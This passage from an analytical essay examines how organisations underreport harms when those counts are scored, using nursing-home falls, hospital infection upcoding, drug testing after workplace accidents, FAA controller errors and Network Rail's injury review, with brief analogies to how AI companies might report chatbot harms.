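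Five-star nursing homes left out 45% of falls, and one-star homes left out 43%. If homes hid falls to win stars, five-star homes should have left out noticeably more. The similar rates are only weak evidence against that explanation, because a home could gain very little even by hiding every fall. Falls are one of 15 quality measures in the rating, which also covers staffing and inspections.

Comparing long-stay and short-stay residents is a better test of whether ratings lead homes to hide falls. Only falls by long-stay residents (more than 100 days) count towards the stars, so a home that cared about its rating should hide those first. But homes failed to report 27% of falls by long-stay residents and 54% of falls by short-stay ones. University of Chicago researchers found the same pattern in serious falls from 2011 to 2015, when homes recorded 62.9% of those by long-stay residents and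 47.2% of those by short-stay ones, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Staff probably know long-stay residents better, which could conceal a smaller effect of the rating, but the rating can't be the main reason for the missing falls.

Differences between places support the same conclusion. Homes in South Dakota failed to report 21% of falls and homes in Washington, DC, 64%, although the same federal website rates them all. HHS OIG suspects that some states train or inspect their homes better. For-profit homes failed to report a larger share of falls than government-owned ones (45% against 33%), as one would expect if money influenced reporting. However, the gap between urban homes (48%) and rural homes (31%) was larger.

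The home health agencies missed more falls than the nursing homes, although they had less at stake. CMS first published their fall rates in April 2022, after the period the inspectors studied, and at the time the rates affected neither their star ratings nor their pay. The agencies may have expected publication, and a nurse who visits twice a week may well not hear about a fall, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether higher stakes lead to more underreporting. But a provider can clearly leave half of its falls unreported even without strong pressure from a score.

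Some evidence favours the incentive explanation. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* compares how nursing homes report urinary tract infections, whose rates CMS publishes, and pneumonia, whose rates it does not. Homes reported both poorly, but they reported pneumonia more often. Pneumonia may be harder to overlook, though the comparison does hold the kind of provider constant.

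Most of the missing falls probably come from carelessness and ignorance, but some homes probably also leave falls out on purpose. A single year of data can't show how common this is. Observing the same providers before and after the stakes change would help. The motive matters little to a family choosing a home, because the published rate misleads them either way.

### What the second record misses

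Matching gives a capture rate only for harms that appear in the second record. Hospital bills identify a fall by a cause-of-injury code, which hospitals add voluntarily. Records from Medicare's private insurance plans are often less complete than the other records. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, warns that insurance claims miss many falls, medication errors and delayed diagnoses. A fall that neither the nursing home nor the hospital recorded is missing from the study, so the true capture rate is probably lower than 57%.

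Charts have a different weakness, which is that the hospital's own staff write them. A doctor usually has good reason to record a patient's bleeding even if nobody files an incident report, because the next doctor needs to know about it. But harm that no one noticed won't be in the chart either.

The result also depends on how researchers treat cases they can't match. The inspectors found no form at all for 5,757 serious falls among home health patients, 13% of the total, and left them out. Counting them as unreported would have raised the unreported share from 55% to 61%.

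For AI products, the main difficulty would be finding an independent record of the harm. Hospitals have one code for a fall on icy stairs and another for a fall from a motorised scooter, so a researcher can find falls in a year's bills. A similar study of chatbots would need doctors or crisis lines to note in a searchable form that a chatbot was involved. Even then, the researcher would have to find out which company made the chatbot and whether that company had received a report.

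### Adding hospital bills to the score

CMS has responded by building the inspectors' method into the measure, with specifications for a falls count in three steps. The first step counts falls with major injury from the provider's form, as before. The second adds falls that the provider recorded without a major injury, if a hospital bill shows one. The third adds falls that appear only in the bills. According to CMS (2025), a panel of 12 outside experts split evenly on whether to include the third step, and the agency included it. The results for 2024 come from two of its reports, *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025) and *Skilled Nursing Facility—Falls with Major Injury Respecification* (2025), which covers short stays.

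| What CMS counts | Long stays: average rate | Long stays: homes with no such falls | Short stays: average rate | Short stays: homes with no such falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home's form alone | 3.67% | 11.6% | 0.91% | 52.1% |
| Plus recorded falls whose injury appears in a bill | 4.17% | 8.7% | 1.50% | 37.6% |
| Plus falls that appear only in bills | 9.36% | 1.5% | 1.73% | 32.7% |

The average rate for long stays more than doubles, and nearly all of the increase comes from falls that appear only in hospital bills. Some of the added falls are milder than those the inspectors studied, because the new measure includes emergency department visits and a longer list of injuries, including broken teeth. The increase therefore doesn't mean that homes had hidden six falls in ten.

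For short stays, most of the increase comes from the second step, where the home had recorded the fall but not the major injury. This amounts to reclassification, but it could be innocent, since a nurse who calls an ambulance may not yet know that the resident's hip is broken.

A more complete count can still be a poor measure of care. To test the measure, a CMS contractor divided each home's residents into two random halves and compared their fall rates. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.46 for long stays and from 0.19 to 0.26 for short stays. Chance still has a large influence on a home's rate, especially for short stays. Homes with more nursing staff also had slightly more falls, though the contractor had expected fewer, possibly because better-staffed homes are quicker to send residents for X-rays. The measure also doesn't adjust for how frail residents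 are.

A nursing home cannot change a hospital's bill, but it decides whether to call an ambulance. The new count therefore gives it a reason, in principle, to keep an injured resident out of hospital, which would be worse than failing to report the injury. An AI company scored on hospital records could face a similar temptation if its chatbot advised users on whether to see a doctor.

The new measure took effect for home health agencies on 1 January 2026, according to the trade newsletter Home Health Line. Nursing homes are further behind. AHCA, the industry's trade association, told members in *CMS Releases Technical Specification for Updated SNF QRP Falls with Major Injury* that the change applied to the short-stay measure and that the falls measure in the star rating would not change for now.

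CMS has also begun audits that compare the forms with medical records at selected nursing homes. The audits should catch falls that staff recorded in a resident's notes but left off the form. They will be less likely to catch a fall that nobody wrote down, because the home keeps the medical records too.

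## Before and after: reporting when stakes are added or removed

Places where the stakes changed on a known date give better evidence on whether scores distort reporting than a single year of nursing-home data does. Researchers can compare reports before and after the change, then subtract the trend over the same period in a group the change didn't affect. This removes influences common to both groups, such as a recession or a new treatment.

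Even then, reports could fall because harm was prevented or because they were suppressed. To tell which, a study needs another measure that would change under one explanation but not the other.

### Medicare stops paying for hospital infections

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for each type of stay, and the price goes up if the patient has certain complications. Until October 2008, a hospital that gave a patient an infection could therefore earn more for treating it. Medicare then stopped paying extra for certain conditions that patients acquire in hospital, including bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) and urinary infections from catheters. Medicare still pays extra if the patient arrived with the condition, and the hospital itself marks on the bill whether the patient did.

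Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, compared these two infections with one the rule didn't cover, pneumonia in patients on ventilators. They used data that 398 hospitals and health systems had reported to a national surveillance system, not billing records. Rates of all three infections were falling long before 2008, and none fell significantly faster afterwards. For bloodstream infections, the estimated ratio of the rate after the policy to the rate before it was 1.00. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the decline already under way would have looked like an effect of the policy.

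A flat count is easier to interpret than a falling one. Prevention and suppression would both have lowered the surveillance figures, so hospitals probably did not do much more of either, at least in that record. They might have become better at finding infections at the same time, which would hide a real improvement. But the penalty may have been too small to matter, because many infected patients have other complications that raise the hospital's payment anyway, and the hospital lost nothing in those cases.

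However, the payment depended on what hospitals wrote on their bills, which the surveillance figures don't show. Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2015) looked for infections that patients had caught in hospital but that the hospital billed as present on admission, a practice they call upcoding. Upcoding can't be detected from a single bill, and a hospital that bills for many infected arrivals may just have sicker patients. They therefore compared states with different laws on reporting harmful events, since hospitals under stricter laws have more reason to record infections correctly.

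Suppose that for every 10,000 stays, hospitals in a strict state bill 60 infections as acquired in hospital and 40 as present on admission, while hospitals in a lax state bill 40 as acquired in hospital and 60 as present on admission. Better care in the lax state could explain the first difference, but it wouldn't make more patients arrive infected. Sicker patients would push both numbers up. Both differences would be explained if hospitals in the lax state relabelled 20 hospital-acquired infections as present on admission. From similar patterns in real claims, Bastani and colleagues estimated that hospitals upcode more than 10,000 infections a year, at an added cost of $200 million, or roughly $20,000 each.

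The main rival explanation is that the states differ in other ways. Hospitals in lax states might test more patients on arrival and so find more infections that really were there. Bastani and colleagues used a statistical technique, instrumental variables, to isolate the effect of the reporting laws, but it works only if the laws are unrelated to other causes of infection. They also compared states, not years, so their results can't show how much upcoding the 2008 rule caused. Upcoding also doesn't have to be fraud. The later journal version, *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, acknowledges that hospitals may misreport unintentionally, and a doctor who finds an infection on a patient's second day may not know where it began.

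The two studies are compatible. A hospital can have as many infections as before, report them faithfully to a surveillance system that doesn't affect its income, and label some of them wrongly on its bills. Bastani and colleagues warn that raising penalties alone may not reduce infections and may make the problem worse. The same can happen in the small model of prevention and suppression when suppression is easy, and changing a code on a bill takes almost no effort.

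Medicare still raised the penalties, and since October 2014 two programmes have compared hospitals' infection rates with national benchmarks. One can raise or lower a hospital's Medicare payments for inpatients by up to 2%, and the other cuts payments to the worst performers by up to 1%. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* (2020) found no improvement in infection rates associated with these programmes. Reported rates would have fallen if hospitals had prevented more infections or if many had started hiding them, so this result is again evidence against both. But the programmes use the same surveillance system that Lee and colleagues used, and its figures are a less trustworthy check on hospitals' bills now that they affect hospitals' payments.

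Deaths are harder to relabel than the conditions hospitals are scored on. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* (2022) found that a hospital's rate of those conditions did not predict whether its trauma patients died. This is weak evidence that the rates are inaccurate, because a trauma patient's survival depends mostly on their injuries.

### Drug tests after every accident

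Some policies make reporting risky for the person who reports, without scoring anyone on the number of reports. Morantz and Mas (2008), in *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?*, studied a large American retail chain that began in 2004 to test employees for drugs when they reported an accident, whoever was to blame. The employee gave a cheek swab in front of a supervisor, and the company dismissed everyone who tested positive. Both before and after testing began, employees had to report every injury or face discipline.

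The chain introduced the tests district by district, so Morantz and Mas could compare 17 districts that adopted testing with 27 that did not, from mid-2002 to mid-2007. They controlled for hours worked, lasting differences between districts and trends common to all of them. Claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, fell by about 12%, and reports of injuries that needed only first aid fell by about 18%. To check whether chance could produce such a result, they gave made-up starting dates to randomly chosen districts a thousand times. Fewer than 1% of these trials produced as large a fall in compensation claims.

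The tests may have made the shops safer, since employees who give up drugs or take more care should have fewer accidents. Or employees may have had just as many accidents but reported fewer of them. Even someone who never takes drugs might not report an injury, for fear of a false positive or out of dislike for the test. Morantz and Mas had no independent record of injuries, so they compared how much reports of different kinds of injury had declined. Reports of all kinds should have declined if employees were safer, but minor or easily hidden injuries should have declined most if employees were hiding them. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

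| Type of report | Change after testing began |
|---|---|
| First aid only: cuts | +19% |
| First aid only: other injuries | −27% |
| Compensation claim, medical costs only | −14% |
| Compensation claim, lost work | −6% (not statistically significant) |
| All compensation claims: sudden injuries | −13% |
| All compensation claims: gradual injuries | −35% |

Employees hiding injuries would explain most of this better than work becoming safer. Claims for injuries serious enough to keep someone off work hardly fell, at least when the count excludes injuries that develop gradually, such as carpal tunnel syndrome. Claims for gradual injuries fell most, and these are the easiest to hide because an employee can blame a sore wrist on something outside work. Although gradual injuries were officially exempt from testing, managers told unsure supervisors "When in doubt, test", and the company dismissed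 at least one employee who had reported one.

Cuts give mixed evidence on whether workers hid injuries. They bleed, so they should be harder to hide than bruises. First-aid reports of cuts rose, while reports of other minor injuries fell by more than a quarter. Drug testing is unlikely to have caused more cuts, so the rise probably reflects better reporting. Company officials said the new programme had reminded staff and supervisors of their duty to report. The programme may therefore have increased the share of visible injuries that were reported and reduced the share for injuries that are easier to hide. However, among injuries that needed a doctor but no time off, cuts fell slightly more than other injuries, which hiding doesn't explain.

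Morantz and Mas call all this "circumstantial evidence" of underreporting, which seems right. Hiding probably accounts for part of the fall, but their data can't show how much. They mention that drug users may be especially prone to minor injuries, in which case less drug use would produce a similar pattern, but they know of no data that support this. Testing may also have deterred false claims. Estimates of how many claims are fraudulent range from 1% to more than 20%, so some of the missing reports may have been false.

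Claims fell much more among full-time employees, who had more to lose than part-timers. By the time of the study, the company had dismissed 108 people under the programme, about one for every hundred tests. That rate is a poor guide to how many employees used drugs, because people who hid their injuries never took the test.

The policy saved the company money, whatever the reason for the drop in claims. In the districts with testing, the drop saved about $93,000 every four weeks, and the tests cost about $7,000. If employees were hiding injuries, part of that saving came from shifting costs to them or to their families' health insurance. The company may also have left hazards in place that injury reports would have revealed. Health insurance records could help show whether employees were hiding injuries. If employees in the districts with testing began to see their own doctors about more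 sprains and bruises while their claims at work fell, that would suggest they were.

An AI company could unintentionally create a similar deterrent by checking users' accounts for breaches of its terms whenever they reported harm, and closing some accounts as a result. People who had broken a rule would learn not to report harm, and so would some who hadn't.

### Controller errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

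US air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a set distance apart, usually three miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically near airports. A controller who lets two aircraft get closer than that commits an operational error, and may have to retrain or stop directing traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, had national goals for reducing the most serious of these errors. It had no such goal for cases where a pilot caused the loss of separation in the air, and it didn't grade their severity. A facility could therefore improve its figures by blaming the pilot.

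The radar facility that handles arrivals and departures around Dallas–Fort Worth airport found two ways to record fewer errors. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) describes the first. From 1996, the facility's manager had supervisors take controllers' word for whether they had made an error, although FAA policy required a formal investigation that included replaying radar and voice recordings. The practice continued for years, even under a new manager, who told investigators she had not known about it. When they informed her, she ordered her staff to replay the recordings for every suspected error, and the FAA promised two years of unannounced checks.

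Whistleblowers soon complained again. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers now carried out the investigations but misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007. They recorded 39 as pilot errors and 23 as "non-events", meaning that the aircraft had stayed far enough apart. Fifteen of the 62 belonged to the two most serious categories of controller error. The 2005 reform had closed one route for losing reports, but controller errors still went unreported because managers reclassified them.

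The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often picked a sensor that showed enough distance between the aircraft and ignored the one that had fed the controller's screen. They also closed cases on the grounds that the controller and pilot had coordinated properly, when recordings showed they had done so only after the aircraft were already too close. The quality assurance manager was supposed to catch such mistakes, but the managers who wanted few errors wrote that person's performance review.

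From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 errors that Dallas–Fort Worth recorded as pilot errors (25%) should have been classified as controller errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other radar facilities. If Dallas–Fort Worth had misclassified errors at the same rate as the other facilities, the chance of 8 or more in 32 would have been about one in a million. The investigators concluded that the misclassification was intentional, and added that the only other explanation was negligence or incompetence.

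The investigators couldn't establish a motive. Pay is an unlikely one, and they found no evidence that it played a part. FAA employees' raises depended partly on whether the agency met at least 27 of 30 national targets. Only one of those targets concerned controller errors, and one facility among more than 125 had almost no influence on the result. Two managers told the investigators they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming controllers, which could reflect loyalty to colleagues as easily as ambition. But the error count did affect the facility's reputation. In August 2007, during the investigation, FAA named it the region's large radar facility of the year, an award based partly on the number of errors.

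Most facilities had the same national goal as Dallas–Fort Worth but mostly classified recorded incidents correctly, which suggests that the goal alone was not enough to corrupt the records. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) examined 372 incidents at other facilities and found only 3 that managers should have recorded as controller errors. It projected between one and seven misclassified pilot errors across the rest of the country in a year. The exact rate elsewhere is uncertain because the earlier investigation had found 14 in under five months, but on either figure most recorded incidents were classified correctly.

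The audit sampled only incidents that someone had already noticed. High-altitude control centres had software that detected losses of separation automatically, but facilities around airports relied on controllers to report their own. If a controller didn't report one, the auditors usually had no incident to sample. They could therefore measure reclassification fairly well, but not how often controllers failed to report incidents.

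A programme meant to encourage honesty also kept some of the misclassified errors from being noticed. It let pilots at many airlines report safety problems without fear of punishment. When Dallas–Fort Worth blamed a pilot at one of these airlines, FAA inspectors often passed the case to the programme without checking it. If the programme's reviewers decided that the pilot had done nothing wrong, they closed the case without sending it back to the facility, so nobody asked whether the controller was responsible. At least three other pilots received letters of warning or correction over incidents that the facility had misclassified.

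### When reporting becomes safe

The FAA removed the facility's two top managers in 2008, according to Quality Digest's *Ensuring Proper Reporting of Airspace Errors* (2008). It also told controllers that they could report unsafe situations without fear of reprisal. AVweb's *Controller Mistakes In Dallas Misclassified, Now Forgiven* described this change as an amnesty and mentioned the worry that it would keep weak controllers in their jobs. Pilots had long been able to report confidentially to a NASA system, and controllers now had their own non-punitive programme.

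Recorded controller errors rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 financial years. FAA officials attributed the increase mainly to better reporting, citing the new programme. That is plausible, but they would also have had reason to give the same explanation if controllers had become more dangerous.

A rise in reports can't by itself show whether harm has increased, because the number of reports is the number of harms multiplied by the capture rate. A system with 1,000 errors a year and a capture rate of 20% gets 200 reports. Suppose it then grants protection and receives 300. There may still be 1,000 errors, with the capture rate up to 30%. Errors may have halved because people learned from the reports, with the capture rate up to 60%. Or errors may have risen to 1,500, with the capture rate still at 20%. A manager who has to explain the increase will naturally prefer one of the first two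 explanations.

Deciding between them requires a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report and that worked the same way before and after the change. The high-altitude centres nearly had one, because their software had flagged losses of separation for years. Errors there rose by 39% over the same period, and the inspector general concluded that part of the national increase was real. If errors had risen by 39% everywhere, the capture rate would have needed to rise by only about a tenth to produce the national figure.

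This check is also imperfect, because someone still had to decide whether a controller was at fault after the software raised an alert, and a less punitive atmosphere may have made those decisions more honest. Having the same panel classify a random sample of alerts from both years, without knowing which year each came from, would remove that doubt. The panel would need the recordings, but FAA policy required facilities to keep radar data for only 45 days.

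Denmark changed the stakes for hospitals nationwide in January 2004, when its Act on Patient Safety came into force. The Act requires health workers to report harmful events and near misses to a national system, and bars employers, health authorities and courts from punishing them for reporting. Reports grew over the following years. This is evidence that a country can collect large numbers of reports without punishing the people who make them, though many people cite the law as proof that protection works.

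The Danish case is weaker evidence that the protection caused the growth in reports, because the same law made reporting compulsory, and a duty to report can raise numbers without any promise of immunity. The law also applied throughout Denmark at once, so there were no Danish hospitals outside it to compare. There was no earlier national count either, because the law created the system. Denmark later opened the system to general practice and municipal care, and then to patients and their relatives, so the totals from different years don't cover the same events or the same people.

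A chart review like the one in American hospitals could have distinguished between these explanations if reviewers had applied the same criteria to random samples from before and after 2004. Introducing protection a year earlier in some regions than in others would also have provided a comparison group.

AI operators can more easily run such a test, because conversation logs record much of what a chatbot did whether or not anyone complains. An operator could take a random sample of conversations before it made reporting easier or stopped scoring its support desk on complaints, and another sample afterwards. Reviewers outside the scored team could look for harmful answers in both. If reports doubled but harmful answers were no more common, the capture rate would probably have risen. The logs would not show harm that developed after the user closed the chat, and the operator would have to save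 the first sample before its deletion rules removed it.

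## Inquiries into injury counts that were used as targets

Most organisations examine their injury counts only after someone finds the figures suspicious, when it is too late to plan a comparison. An inquiry can still question the people who kept the records and the people who stayed silent. One of the most thorough concerns Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure with about 35,000 staff and some 65,500 contractors' workers. In 2010 its chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) to establish how many injuries were missing from its figures, and why. For RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), a small team held 81 interviews, opened a confidential reporting line and analysed five years of data. (RIDDOR is the set of regulations that obliges British employers to report deaths and certain injuries at work.)

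### How Network Rail scored safety

Network Rail's main score was the accident frequency rate, the number of deaths, major injuries and lost-time injuries per 100,000 hours worked over the past 12 months. Major injuries include amputations, most broken bones and anything that keeps a person in hospital for more than 24 hours. A lost-time injury is a lesser one that leaves someone unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days in a row. The rate gives all of them equal weight, so a company with ten deaths scores the same as one of equal size with ten bad sprains. Network Rail introduced targets for the rate in 2004 and lowered them every year. The target for 2009/10 was 0.196. The company reported a rate of 0.159 and then set the next target at 0.150.

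Two other schemes rewarded low injury counts. From 2006, teams earned certificates for 100, 200 or 300 days without a reportable injury, and fleeces and mugs for a full year. From October 2007, a league table ranked the 40 maintenance units. Units lost 50 points for a lost-time injury and gained points for certificates, so by 2009/10 an average unit could lose another 4,300 points if the injury ended a year without reportable injuries. Managers of the ten lowest units had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance.

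Injuries affected the table less than staff believed. About 40% of the points came from safety tours by managers, and when Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without injuries and certificates, no unit moved more than nine places. But the unit that moved the most fell from 29th to 38th, which would have put it in the bottom ten.

Front-line workers told RSSB that the league table would not stop them from reporting an injury. Their managers felt more pressure, and some reportedly gave people who reported accidents less overtime or worse shifts. After each reportable accident, the injured person's section manager had to travel to London to see the director. These meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety, but managers expected a reprimand. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely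 to have off?"

### Contractors' fear of losing work

Network Rail had little experience of judging contractors in 2004, so it compared their accident frequency rates with its own. It later set a separate target for each main contractor working more than a million hours a year, and circulated the results. At a million hours, one reportable injury gives a rate of 0.10 and two give 0.20. If such a company had to meet the national target of 0.150, a second reportable injury, even a strained back, would make it miss. After that, further injuries that year would not change whether it had met the target.

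In 2006 Network Rail suspended the contractor Carillion from bidding for new work over safety concerns that included its accident rate. Other contractors concluded that a high rate would cost them contracts, and some thought Carillion had suffered partly because it reported honestly. Formally, companies had to submit accident statistics before they could bid, but no particular rate disqualified them. When the review's director asked a meeting of contractors whether anyone had lost work because of the rate, two immediately said yes, though the details they gave concerned safety in general. A Network Rail employee also described an attitude of "get them off the job" towards companies with high rates. There is therefore stronger evidence that contractors feared losing work than that they often lost it, but fear alone can stop a company reporting. If a hospital's contract for a chatbot capped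 the number of reported harms, a small supplier could likewise become afraid to report them.

Workers had their own reasons not to report injuries. Contractors relied heavily on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, and workers on these contracts feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an injury. Some contractors said it was not uncommon to test everyone near an accident for drugs and alcohol. Zero-hours workers could then wait up to ten days for the results without pay. The retail chain that Morantz and Mas studied tested the employee who reported an accident, but on the railway one person's report could leave a whole gang without pay.

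### One lost-time injury for every major injury

In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation told Network Rail that it was reporting suspiciously few lost-time injuries. Network Rail had reported about one for each major injury, when the regulator would have expected at least two. That expectation came from the "accident pyramid", H.W. Heinrich's idea from the 1930s that minor accidents far outnumber serious ones. Researchers disagree about the exact proportions and about how much the pyramid explains. But the check needs only Morantz and Mas's assumption that minor injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, so lost-time injuries should disappear from the records faster than major ones.

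The table gives the number of lost-time injuries per major injury in Network Rail's corrected records. The Maintenance function mostly used the company's own staff, and Infrastructure Projects mostly used contractors.

| | 2005/06 | 2006/07 | 2007/08 | 2008/09 | 2009/10 | Second half of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Infrastructure Projects | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
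| Construction industry | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Extractive industries and utilities | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | – | – |

To estimate how many lost-time injuries were missing, RSSB treated the number of major injuries as roughly correct and assumed that there were really three lost-time injuries for each major one. It multiplied the major injuries by three and subtracted the lost-time injuries on record. This gave about 480 missing injuries in Infrastructure Projects over five years and 112 in Maintenance over the last two, when Maintenance's ratio had clearly fallen. The two functions had recorded 854, so about 41% of the total was missing (the review gives 42%). With a ratio of 2.7, the level in the second half of 2010, the estimate falls to about 500, or 37%. The published range is therefore 500 to 600 missing injuries, which implies that roughly 60% were recorded.

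The range depends almost entirely on the assumed ratio, so it is less precise than it looks. By the same arithmetic, the construction industry's ratio of two to one would give only 250 to 300 missing injuries, which is probably too low because construction firms under-report as well. London Underground's track and signalling staff recorded five or six lost-time injuries per major injury in the last two years, which would put the number missing at well over a thousand. If Network Rail's staff and contractors were also hiding some major injuries, the estimate is too low whatever the ratio.

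Real prevention could also have lowered the ratio. Network Rail had issued better gloves and banned Stanley knives for stripping cables, and such measures prevent cuts but not falls from height. In mid-2010, the company briefed everyone again on the reporting rules and began checking reports more closely. The ratio rose to 2.7 within months, even though the company had not withdrawn the gloves, and this rise is the best evidence against prevention as the explanation.

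Most of that increase may have come from a change in how Network Rail classified injuries. In six four-week periods of 2009, staff and contractors reported 835 minor injuries, and Network Rail classed 32 of them as lost-time. In the same periods of 2010, they reported 801, of which it classed 82 as lost-time. If the increase had come from people no longer hiding injuries, the total would have risen too, although a rise of 50 in about 800 reports would be easy to miss.

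An auditor could run a similar check on an AI company by comparing complaints about mild distress with reports of hospital admissions or deaths. Nobody knows what ratio is normal for a chatbot, so only a sudden change in the company's own ratio would mean much. The auditor would still have to check whether a new version of the model had reduced mild harm but not severe harm.

### Misread rules, separate databases and deliberate silence

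Some injuries went unreported because the forms didn't match the law. Network Rail's accident form recorded how many days the worker had lost, and the central database marked the injury as reportable if the number was more than three. A track worker who returned the next morning and spent two weeks on light duties had lost no days, so the database didn't flag the injury, although the regulations required a report. Managers, many of whom had learned the rules by word of mouth, also wrongly left out accidents that had aggravated an old back or knee problem.

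Other injuries were recorded in one database but missing from another. Network Rail's regular safety report to its directors drew on two departmental systems, the regulator's figures came from a third, and nobody routinely compared them. When the company rechecked five years of records, it found 75 major injuries that were missing from the directors' report, about 14% of the total. The gap narrowed after 2006/07 while the pressure on managers grew, so the targets probably did little to cause it. The same recheck added a net of only 76 lost-time injuries. Old records often didn't show whether a worker had been fit for normal duties, and it was too late to ask. Most of the 500 to 600 missing injuries are therefore inferred from statistics and can't be traced to particular workers.

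RSSB nevertheless concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. Interviewees described unwritten policies against reporting among contractors, and payments to injured staff who came back on light duties. Some managers deliberately did not check whether an injured person had recovered by the fourth day. Injured workers struggled on with help from colleagues or, if they had a few days off after the accident, told nobody. A company could also improve its injury rate without changing its injury count, by moving working hours from one project to another.

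The interviews are good evidence that all this happened, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for most of the missing injuries. The reviewers said they had not spoken to a statistically representative sample. Of the 36 people who gave information through the confidential line, 31 thought there was a problem, but people without a complaint had little reason to call. However, some line managers had deliberately kept the notice about the line from their staff. Reporting also recovered after a briefing about definitions, which would correct misunderstandings but not make a contractor less afraid of losing work. But by then the regulator and the unions were watching, and Network Rail had stopped deducting league-table points for injuries, so fear may have eased too.

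The reviewers could show that scoring was one plausible source of pressure among several not to report accidents, but with one company and no comparison group, they could not show how many reports it suppressed. The timing is consistent with scoring having an effect. The ratio in Infrastructure Projects was already low in 2005/06, soon after Network Rail began judging contractors by their accident rates. In Maintenance it fell most clearly from 2008/09, the first full year of the league table. But the company was also reorganising repeatedly, and staff feared that anyone who reported an accident would be among the first to be made redundant. Many also believed that days off after an accident would count against them under the company's sickness absence rules.

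### Directors who believed their own figures

The reviewers found no evidence that directors had manipulated the statistics or told anyone not to report. Directors thought the accident rate was falling because of the gloves, the new working practices and the league table itself. Their safety training didn't cover injury ratios, and the regulator had mentioned the falling ratio in papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 without asking for any action. Some members of the panel that oversaw the review said that directors welcomed good news and became defensive about bad news. A 2006 report on workshops with track workers had described many of the same problems with reporting, but the reviewers couldn't tell what the company had done with it.

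Directors' bonuses had little to do with the under-reporting of injuries. The bonus formula used measures such as punctuality and cost, though a pay committee could adjust the result for safety. In 2009/10 the committee cut the awards by a fifth, mainly because three workers had died. Correcting the count of lost-time injuries would have raised the company's severity-weighted measure of harm by only about 5.5%, because that measure counts 200 such injuries as one death. RSSB found an "indirect linkage" between safety figures and bonuses but concluded that it had not been a significant driver of the under-reporting. Network Rail (2011) reported this in its press release as a "clear conclusion that there was no link".

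That conclusion is less certain for contractors, who worked mainly for the function that accounted for about 80% of the missing injuries. The reviewers did not survey contractors' bonus schemes, but in the one case they mention, a single reportable injury cut the company's bonus by 10–15%. Contractors renewing track also shared a pot of up to £1 million a year according to a scorecard on which the accident rate counted for 6%. One extra injury could cost a contractor as much as £100,000 in a good year.

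SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) reports that the review's director, Anson Jack, blamed "the combination" of targets and culture, "rather than just the targets themselves". His view is supported by the fact that some contractors kept an open reporting culture under the same pressures. But the argument is partly circular. According to the review, any target can work if the culture is "mature enough" to manage perverse incentives, so whenever a target fails, the failure can be blamed on an immature culture. In practice, the reviewers also advised Network Rail to drop the targets, rather than relying on culture alone.

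### After the review

RSSB recommended that Network Rail keep measuring the accident frequency rate but stop using it as a target, and remove it from bonuses, personal objectives and the track renewal scorecard. It said managers should openly discuss the causes with any company whose figures worsened by a statistically significant amount or crossed an industry-wide threshold. It also called for a single database, independent audits and a just culture. RSSB advised Network Rail to monitor the injury ratio but warned against treating three to one as a rigid standard. The ratio would be easy to manipulate if it were scored, because recording a major injury as a lost-time one improves it. Network Rail had misclassified 11 of its own staff's major injuries this way, apparently by mistake.

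Two years later, auditors visited six contractors for Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013). They found that reporting procedures were sound and the league tables had gone. Four contractors' records matched the rail regulator's list of reportable accidents. The other two had recorded more accidents than the regulator had (Carillion 13 against 3, and Babcock 9 against 3), the opposite of what one would expect if they were hiding injuries. Some of the extra accidents fell under Britain's general workplace safety regulator, not the rail regulator. The rail regulator's website also issued no receipts, so contractors could not prove that it had registered their reports. Network Rail was now monitoring the injury ratio, and its accident rate received the reliability grade the rail regulator wanted.

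The auditors still expected some under-reporting of less serious accidents, and comparing records could not reveal unrecorded injuries. They were less confident in the figures for a condition caused by vibrating tools. The condition develops slowly and can end a track worker's career. Network Rail relied partly on staff to declare their own symptoms, and Arup warned that fear of losing their livelihood would "inevitably lead to under reporting".

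### Safety bonuses at Tennessee Valley Authority plants

At three American nuclear sites, a safety bonus led to deliberate concealment of injuries. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that owns power plants, had hired the construction company Stone & Webster for maintenance. According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Cardin* (Alarcón, 2014), the company earned bonuses if injuries at each plant stayed below set levels. Its medical case manager, Walter Cardin, treated injured workers, wrote up their injuries and recommended whether they should count, so one employee handled several of the steps at which a report can disappear.

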